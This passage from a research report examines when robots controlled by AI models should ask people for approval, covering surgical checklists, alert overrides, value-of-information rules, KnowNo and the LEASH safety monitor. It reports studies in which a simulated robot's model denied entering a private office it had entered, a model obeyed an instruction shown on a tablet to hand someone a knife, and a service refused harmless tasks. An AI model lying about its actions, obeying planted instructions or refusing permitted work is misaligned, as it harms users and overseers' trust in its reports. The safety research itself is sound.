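The Leipzig researchers tested whether protection during training does similar harm. They had 21 medical students practise drilling five times each, with or without the drill's automatic stop. Every student then drilled without it, and none injured a protected structure. But even with the protection on, the students had done much of the work themselves. A surgeon who only approves a robot's stitches gets no such practice, so the result may not apply there. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* suggests testing how trainees perform once the guidance is removed.

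### What surgical checklists achieved

Operating teams have their own approval points. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For example, they confirm who the patient is and which part of the body they are about to operate on.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated at eight hospitals around the world before they adopted a checklist with 3,955 treated afterward. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covered more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and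 complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

The most likely explanation is that the hospitals used the checklist differently. The eight hospitals had volunteered, trained their teams and knew that researchers were watching. Their staff also gave more patients all six tracked safety measures, such as antibiotics at the right time, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. Ontario required hospitals to report checklist use, and they reported almost perfect compliance, but a completed form does not prove that anybody thought about the checks. The critical view of safety has a similar problem, since few operation notes describe it correctly.

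Patients in Ontario were already much less likely to die than those in the 2009 study, so the checklist had less room to help. The 2009 study had no control group, so some of its improvement may have come from other changes at the same hospitals. The Ontario result's margin of error runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which is compatible with a modest benefit but rules out a halving like the one in 2009.

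A checklist has an advantage over a button on the surgeon's screen because other people hear the answers. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* warns that a surgeon who acts as the sole decision-maker can ignore colleagues' concerns, with catastrophic results. If the surgeon had to say aloud which duct the robot was about to cut, an assistant looking at the same image could object.

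### Why a high approval rate proves little

Hospital software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and similar dangers, and they dismiss most of the warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found override rates of 49% to 96%. Doctors are often right to dismiss the alerts. *Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alert Overrides in Inpatients* (Nanji et al., 2018) found that doctors overrode 73.3% of alerts, and that about 60% of the overrides the researchers reviewed were appropriate. Sánchez describes a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which about 88% of the alerts were false.

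A hurried doctor has the same reason to approve a robot's plan as to override an alert, because either click lets the work continue. This is true even though approving the plan accepts the machine's advice and overriding the alert rejects it.

Software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer, now ask for permission on a large scale. Anthropic (2026), in *Claude Code auto mode*, reports that users of its programming agent approve 93% of permission requests. The company regards this as a sign of approval fatigue, which is plausible, but the figure alone can't show it. The approval rate *A* depends on three things:

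*A* = 1 − *ph* − (1 − *p*)*f*

Here *p* is the share of requests that are bad, *h* is the share of bad requests that the person refuses, and *f* is the share of good requests that the person refuses. The approval rate is 93% if 7% of requests are bad and the person refuses all of them, and also if 20% are bad and the person refuses only about a third of them.

The lung study shows that an approval rate is a poor measure of supervision when the machine is usually right. The AI was right in 97.7% of readings, so a perfect pathologist would have accepted 97.7% of its diagnoses, and one who accepted everything without looking at the slides would have accepted 100%. To judge supervisors, a hospital needs to know both *h*, the share of bad plans they catch, and *f*, the share of good plans they refuse, since anyone can catch every bad plan by refusing all plans.

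### Asking less often

If the robot asks for approval less often, the surgeon has more time to check each request. If it skips only the requests for plans that are almost certainly sound, bad plans also make up a larger share of those the surgeon reviews, which should make them easier to catch, as in the baggage experiment. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that confining the company's agent to a restricted part of the computer cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. A surgical robot could similarly move without asking within a region well away from any tissue.

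It is dangerous to let the robot decide which approval requests to drop based on its own confidence. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an AI withheld its answer when it was unsure, which reduced the harm from wrong advice but increased the number of problems that clinicians missed. It is safer to decide which requests to drop based on the type of action.

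Designers have little reason to worry that asking for help will make a robot look incompetent. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), people supervised a robot arm while doing a second task. Their average trust rating was 7.37 after the robot succeeded, 7.03 after it asked for help and 6.6 after it failed.

### Choosing between plans and giving reasons

STAR's operator chose between two suture plans, which at least requires looking at how they differ. But both plans came from the same scan, so if the scan was wrong, both plans were too. There is little evidence on whether people are more careful when choosing between plans than when approving or rejecting one. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews experiments in which people chose between two plans for unmanned vehicles, or accepted or rejected advice on air traffic,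 but it is about how openly software shows its reasoning and doesn't compare the two kinds of decision.

A better-tested idea is to have people commit to their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the program made them think before seeing it, for example by having them decide first, than when it gave the advice with an explanation. The participants disliked the designs that helped them most. A surgeon could mark the cystic duct on the screen before the robot shows its planned cut, and the software could then point out any disagreement. This takes a few seconds, but it won't help if the surgeon and the robot have both picked the same wrong duct.

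According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations alone do not consistently reduce automation bias, and they sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The review also notes that people defer more when advice is harder to check. When the robot asks for approval, it should therefore give a reason the surgeon can verify, such as "the left marker has moved 4 mm since you approved this plan".

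### Planting errors

Airports add fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they find. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes doing something similar with doctors by giving them simulated cases with deliberately wrong AI advice, but it does not test the idea.

Planted errors would be the most useful of these remedies for robotic surgery, because only they measure *h* directly. They should be used in a simulator, because in a real operation a flawed plan would waste time while the patient is under anaesthetic, and a software fault could let the robot carry it out. The errors should also resemble real ones, such as a stitch that misses the lower layer or a clip on the wrong duct, since surgeons who learn to spot absurd plans may still approve plausible but wrong ones.

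The number of planted errors has to be fairly large. If a surgeon catches 15 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The simulator should also include many sound plans, because surgeons who know that half the plans are bad will look harder than they would in the operating room. Including sound plans also lets researchers count needless refusals.

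## How can a general-purpose robot decide when to ask?

A general-purpose robot does many different tasks in places nobody has prepared for it, such as homes, offices and care homes. The kidney robot's designers could put an approval point before every cut because they knew in advance that cutting was the dangerous part. The designer of a household robot does not know which tasks its owner will give it, so the robot has to work out which actions need a person's consent.

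### A rule for a single request

A simple rule is to ask when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the planned action is wrong, and *d* is the chance that the person reviewing it notices. *L* is the loss that asking would prevent, and *c* is the loss caused by the pause. *L* is small if the person can easily correct the mistake afterwards.

Suppose a household robot is about to wipe a table, throw away some papers and cut a cable. Each pause to ask takes 50 cents' worth of the owner's time and attention, a figure invented for this example.

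| Action | *p* | *d* | *L* | *p* × *d* × *L* | Ask? | Ask whenever *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the table | 2% | 90% | $2 | $0.04 | No | 28% |
| Throw away the papers | 5% | 80% | $100 | $4.00 | Yes | 0.6% |
| Cut the cable | 1% | 50% | $2,000 | $10.00 | Yes | 0.05% |

The robot has most reason to ask before cutting the cable, even though it is less likely to be wrong about this than about the other two actions, and the owner is less likely to notice a mistake. The owner may not know whether the cable belongs to an old aerial or to the freezer.

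The last column is *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*), the value of *p* above which asking is worthwhile. The robot could skip the question about the cable only if it was wrong less than once in 2,000 times. To show that with 95% confidence, it would have to cut about 6,000 cables without a mistake. When a mistake would do this much harm, the robot's own assessment that it is right is therefore a poor reason not to ask.

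The robot can sometimes lower *L* instead of asking. If it puts the papers in a box that the owner empties once a week, a mistake might cost $5 instead of $100. Then *p* × *d* × *L* is 20 cents, and the robot doesn't need to ask. The owner reviews the whole week's papers at once before emptying the box.

### Each request makes the next one weaker

The rule treats every request separately, but *d* falls if the robot also asks about harmless actions, because people miss more errors when errors are rare.

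If the robot makes only the two worthwhile requests, it averts an expected loss of $14 for $1 of the owner's time, a gain of $13. Suppose it also asks before each of 50 harmless wipes, and the owner, tired of answering, notices only half as many errors of every kind. The two important requests are then worth $7 and the 50 wipes 90 cents in total, but the 52 pauses cost $26, a net loss of about $18. Most of the $31 change is wasted time, but $7 of it comes from weaker checks on the papers and the cable.

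One way to protect *d* is to make *c* rise after each question. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) sets a high cost for interrupting just after it has asked something, then lowers the cost steadily to a minimum. It asks when

*H* > *C*(*t*) × log *n*

where *H* is its uncertainty about the person's goal, *n* is the number of possible goals and *C*(*t*) is the current cost of interrupting. Since log *n* is the highest value *H* can take, the robot asks when its uncertainty, as a share of the maximum, exceeds *C*(*t*). This spaces the questions out, but the formula has no term for the loss. A robot that had just asked which mug to use would be less likely to ask about the cable a few seconds later.

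### Estimating what an answer is worth

Economists call *p* × *d* × *L* a value of information, meaning how much an answer improves a decision on average. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it to decide when AI agents should interrupt their users. They object that fixed confidence thresholds need retuning for every task, and that other methods ignore that some decisions have higher stakes than others. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, but none of these tasks involves a robot.

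*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with a test on planning household tasks. Its assistant, REVOIR, uses a language model to list what the user might mean, with a weight for each possibility. It then simulates the answers to a possible question, works out what it would do after each, and estimates how satisfied the user would be. It asks only if that estimate, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the estimate for acting at once.

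REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It even scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked. Language models that were only told to reason were worse at judging when to ask, and they asked fewer questions the more they reasoned.

The users in these tests were language models that answered according to preferences they had been given. A real owner may answer carelessly or not know the answer. Another limitation is that REVOIR's questions concern what the user wants. The owner of the cable may want what the robot plans to do, while both are wrong about where the cable goes.

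In a separate question-answering test, where users could easily correct the assistant after it acted, REVOIR found that asking first often added nothing. Acting without asking makes sense when a mistake means a misplaced mug, but the user has to find out about the mistake and be able to undo it. Users who rely on the robot's own account may not find out. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put Claude models in control of a simulated robot, in scenarios designed to provoke failures. In 62 of 100 runs, one of the models denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had.

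### Fixed lists of risky actions

A designer can avoid estimating *p* and *L* by listing the actions that always need a check, such as cutting, heating and throwing away. A list is easy to inspect, and it works however confident the robot is. But the same movement can be harmless in one place and harmful in another. For example, opening the gripper is safe when the robot is putting a cup on a coaster, but it destroys a phone held over a bowl of water.

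*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a short, fixed list of operations with a judgement of the scene. It supervises foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind products like ChatGPT, when they control a robot arm. A second AI model reviews the owner's instruction, then each action the first model proposes. During a longer movement, the software also pauses the arm before any operation on the list, and the second model uses the current camera images to give a safety score. The operation goes ahead only if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise the first model has to plan something else or give up the task.

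The list includes only opening the gripper and pouring. A robot carrying a cup of milk over a power strip does neither, so the reviewer has to catch that route before the movement starts. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing monitors other hazards during long movements.

The system was tested on 92 simulated tasks, run three times each, and on 13 tasks with a real arm. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot did harm or came close to it, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand.

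| Model controlling the arm | Simulation, alone | Simulation, with LEASH | Real arm, alone | Real arm, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23 | 0.00 | 15.38 | 0.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48 | 1.45 | 38.46 | 0.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23 | 12.68 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 23.08 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06 | 5.80 | 15.38 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 76.92 | 38.46 |

The simulated results are stronger evidence than the results with the real arm, because each model did each task only once with the real arm, and 13 harmless runs in a row are compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 21%. Some of the harm that remained with GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 came from unsteady movement, which reviewing plans can't correct.

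No person approves anything in this system. A model does the reviewing, which makes *c* in the rule tiny. For the two GPT models tested for time and expense, the reviews lengthened a run by 1.7% on average, from 245 to 249 seconds, and cost about half a cent. Frequent requests also don't tire the reviewer. But it receives the same camera images as the model it reviews, so both may mistake the same dangerous object for a harmless one.

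A list can also set how much the robot must know before it acts. The robot in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) may take a reversible action unless it knows that one of the action's preconditions is false. Before an irreversible action, it must verify that every precondition is true and get permission from ground control. If the records place a spare part in a certain slot, the robot can reach for it without checking first, because finding the slot empty would waste only a few seconds. But it must verify that the power is off before it removes a module, because removing a powered module could cause permanent damage.

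This is a good way to handle ignorance, because the robot stops for lack of knowledge only where a mistake would be permanent. But somebody has to classify every action as reversible or irreversible beforehand. Engineers can do that for a lunar base they designed, but they can hardly do it for a kitchen they have never seen.

### Learning what can be undone

The sorting is difficult because reversibility often depends on the situation. A push that is harmless in the middle of a table may be impossible to undo near the edge. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for training robots, covers five ways a robot can get stuck. It can push an object off the table, overload a joint until the motor burns out, or drop something where neither of its arms can reach. It can also scatter loose grains too widely to gather up, or tape a box shut before putting everything in. Each task has an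 adjustable setting, such as how close the object is to the edge or how firmly the tape sticks.

A robot could learn such differences from recordings. One approach, which doesn't require anyone to label the actions, trains a neural network to tell which of two moments in the same recording came first. The network can only guess when the images show a drawer that people open and close all day, but it can easily tell the order when a glass is whole in one image and broken in the other, which suggests that the change can't be undone.

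The estimate is only as good as the recordings. If people in them unplug cables and plug them back in but never cut one, the network has no basis for judging a cut. It can also rate an action as irreversible just because people rarely undo it, such as hanging a picture. Some of what makes an action reversible never appears on camera, since papers in a bin can be recovered until the morning of the collection. Collecting better data is awkward because someone has to do things that can't be undone, such as breaking glasses. SRT-H's trainers had the same problem with cutting ducts and used pretend cuts to supply the missing data.

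Another approach is to have the robot work out how it would reverse an action. *Inverse Manipulation through Symbolic Planning and Residual Operator Learning* (2026) describes an early system that does this. The system still depends on hand-written descriptions of the scene, and its developers have tried it on only one family of tasks.

Reversing the movement is not enough to undo a mistake. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose grip slips while it is opening a vial. The arm can go back to where it was, but the cap may have moved and the threads may be partly undone. The survey recommends that robots check that the conditions for an irreversible step hold before taking it, and resolve any uncertainty while correction is still possible.

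### Asking when several actions are plausible

The method with the firmest mathematical basis is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). It considers only whether the robot is sure what to do and ignores whether an action can be reversed. For each situation, a language model proposes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.

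These confidences can't be taken at face value, because language models are often confidently wrong. KnowNo therefore calibrates them with a statistical technique called conformal prediction:

1. The team collects *N* example situations, and a person marks the correct action in each. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. For each example, the software calculates a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct action. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
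3. The team chooses a tolerated error rate, ε. The software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This score is called *q̂*.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − *q̂*. If one action is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose.

With 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, the position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, rounded up to 341. If the new situation comes from the same mix as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among theirs. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st is therefore at least 341 in 401, or just over 85%. When it is no higher, the correct action is among those the robot kept. Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular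 examples they collected.

Suppose *q̂* is 0.8, so the robot keeps any action with a confidence of at least 0.2. The owner says "place the bowl in the microwave", and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl a confidence of 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, the robot keeps both actions and asks.

In one test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which it knew. With a target of 75%, it completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked. It needed help on 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, it asked 67% of the time. The guarantee still holds with a weaker language model, but the person has to help more often. In a version of the kitchen test without the robot, one such model could meet the target only by asking 86% of the time.

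### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers how often the robot ends up with a correct action, and it counts all mistakes equally. Suppose that 95 of a robot's 100 tasks are wiping tables and five are cutting cables. The robot could wipe every table properly, cut the wrong cable all five times without asking, and still be well within a 15% error rate. In the microwave example, if the model gave the metal bowl 0.85 and the plastic one 0.1, the metal bowl would be the only option left and the robot would heat it without asking. KnowNo also asks as readily about which side of a bowl to put a block on as about which bowl to heat.

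A designer could set a much lower error rate for dangerous actions, but that takes many more examples. For the cable, the break-even error rate was 1 in 2,000. With 400 examples, the position in the third step would be 401 × 0.9995, which rounds up to 401, and there is no 401st score. The robot would therefore have to keep every action and ask every time. It needs at least 1,999 examples of decisions about cables before it can leave any action out. Labelling them would take only about seven and a half hours at the speed Ren and colleagues report for single-step tasks, but finding 1,999 cables that represent those the robot will encounter in people's homes is much harder.

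Ren and colleagues also explicitly assume that the person always chooses correctly, so *d* is effectively 100%. They further assume that the text given to the language model describes the objects properly and that the robot can carry out the action it picks. The first assumption is less likely to hold when a robot asks on more than half of its steps.

The examples must also resemble the situations that come later. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that this is less plausible over a sequence of steps, because each action changes the situations that follow. Ren and colleagues addressed this by scoring a whole sequence by its least confident correct step. *CoFineLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes the language model for use with conformal prediction, likewise calibrates on the worst error in a whole mission. Both methods account for the links between steps, but not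 for a home that differs from the ones in the examples.

Newer robots often have no list of options to calibrate, because one model turns images and words directly into movements. *INSIGHT* (2025) describes a way for such a model to request help. The method tracks the model's uncertainty from one small piece of output to the next, and a second network learns which patterns tend to come before trouble. This network did best when people had labelled the moments when the robot needed help. Conformal prediction, used only for comparison, did not suit movements that unfold over time. The *INSIGHT* detector is more practical but lacks conformal prediction's mathematical guarantee, and it still measures uncertainty rather than loss.

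### What developers document

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced two Google models in July 2026. One controls the body of a humanoid robot, and the other, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the task and talks to people. The planning model can refuse to pass on an unsafe command. Google also introduced a test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures, among other things, whether the planning model asks for human intervention when it is uncertain.

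That is closer to KnowNo than to an approval point before a dangerous act, since the model's uncertainty prompts the request. Neither Parada's announcement nor the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists physical actions that always need a person's consent, though the announcement refers readers to a separate safety report for details. The model card prohibits customers from using the model for safety-critical work, including health care and transport. The ban also covers any other setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or damage to property, which would include much housework if taken literally.

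Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that halts a humanoid when someone comes near and restarts it once the area is clear, without asking anyone. This interlock-like behaviour is sensible if the only danger is a collision, but nobody checks whether the task still makes sense after the interruption. The stop button on the ARTS research robot, by contrast, needs a separate reset before the arms can move again.

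Zhu and colleagues also tested two commercial services that control robots over the internet, using an adapted set of 13 simulated tasks. One, the Dream API, did no harm in 39 runs but completed only 28.2% of them safely. It would not even put down a plate after the user had mentioned a peanut allergy. The other, PokeBot's RoboAPI, did harm in 59.0% of runs and completed none safely. Zhu and colleagues adapted the setups for both services, so the results may not reflect how the services perform on the robots they were built for.

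Text-only tests can also make the underlying models seem safer than they are. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that five Claude models nearly always behaved well when they read about six everyday situations, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. One brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs. These rates come from stress tests and don't predict what would happen in homes, but they show that a model can respond well to a written description of a situation, yet fail to recognise that situation when controlling a robot, and so miss the need to ask.

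There are few good measurements of how robots ask questions. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reviews the available tests and finds none that scores whether real robots do what real users intended over repeated sessions. It recommends that such a test report how many clarifying questions the robot asked and how often people had to intervene. Even a good score would not settle what a particular robot is allowed to do in a particular building. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing such robots, identifies this gap in ASIMOV-Agentic.

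### How a home differs from an operating room

A surgeon who approves a cut has spent years learning what a good one looks like, but the owner of a household robot has no training in judging its plans. The owner may also be out, or the person the robot asks may be a child, a guest or someone with dementia. Each of these problems lowers *d* or raises *c*.

It can also be unclear who has answered the robot's question. HYDROS, the waterjet robot for the prostate, accepts authorisation only on the surgeon's screen. A household robot takes instructions from speech and from what it sees, so they can come from anyone. In one of Zhu and colleagues' simulations, the user had asked for the ketchup, but GPT-6.1 Sol picked up the knife after a tablet in view displayed an instruction to put it in the person's hand. A false written approval could mislead a robot in the same way.

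Surgeons also agree on the steps of a gallbladder removal, so a designer can identify the moment before the clip and the cut. A task like "tidy the living room" has no agreed steps, and the dangerous action may not look like a step at all. The surroundings also change. In another of the simulated tasks, a cat jumps into a laundry basket while the robot is lifting a dumbbell into it. STAR's designers knew the bowel would move and could set a limit of 3 mm, but the designers of a general-purpose robot can't list everything that might move.

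Household work involves many small actions. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine robots in a care home in 2036, carrying coffee, changing sheets and bringing water for pills. They point out that a robot that is right 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. If a member of staff spent ten seconds approving each movement, the approvals for one robot would take nearly 28 hours a day. Even a robot that knew exactly which 100 movements would go wrong, and asked only about those, would need an answer about every 14 minutes, day and night. By contrast, STAR's operator had only about 20 stitches to supervise and nothing else to do.

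The last difference is that a general-purpose robot may work near people who never agreed to have it there. A surgical patient consents before the operation, and everyone else in the room works there. In a care home, a resident who orders coffee can accept the risk of being scalded, but can't accept it for the neighbour whose chair the robot passes, so the *L* in the rule should include the neighbour's loss too. Asking can also intrude on bystanders, because any picture the robot sends its supervisor shows whoever is in the scene. *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* counts surveillance among the dangers that the rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars do not adequately cover. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards or ethics.

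Keeping the robot away from people also solves only part of the problem, because much of the work in a home or care home is done beside them. Two of Zhu and colleagues' tasks with the real arm were to move a cleaver around a person's hand and to hand someone a small knife. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never completed either task safely. In several runs with LEASH, the arm rose and the model then either declined to continue or moved the knife far from the hand it was supposed to reach.
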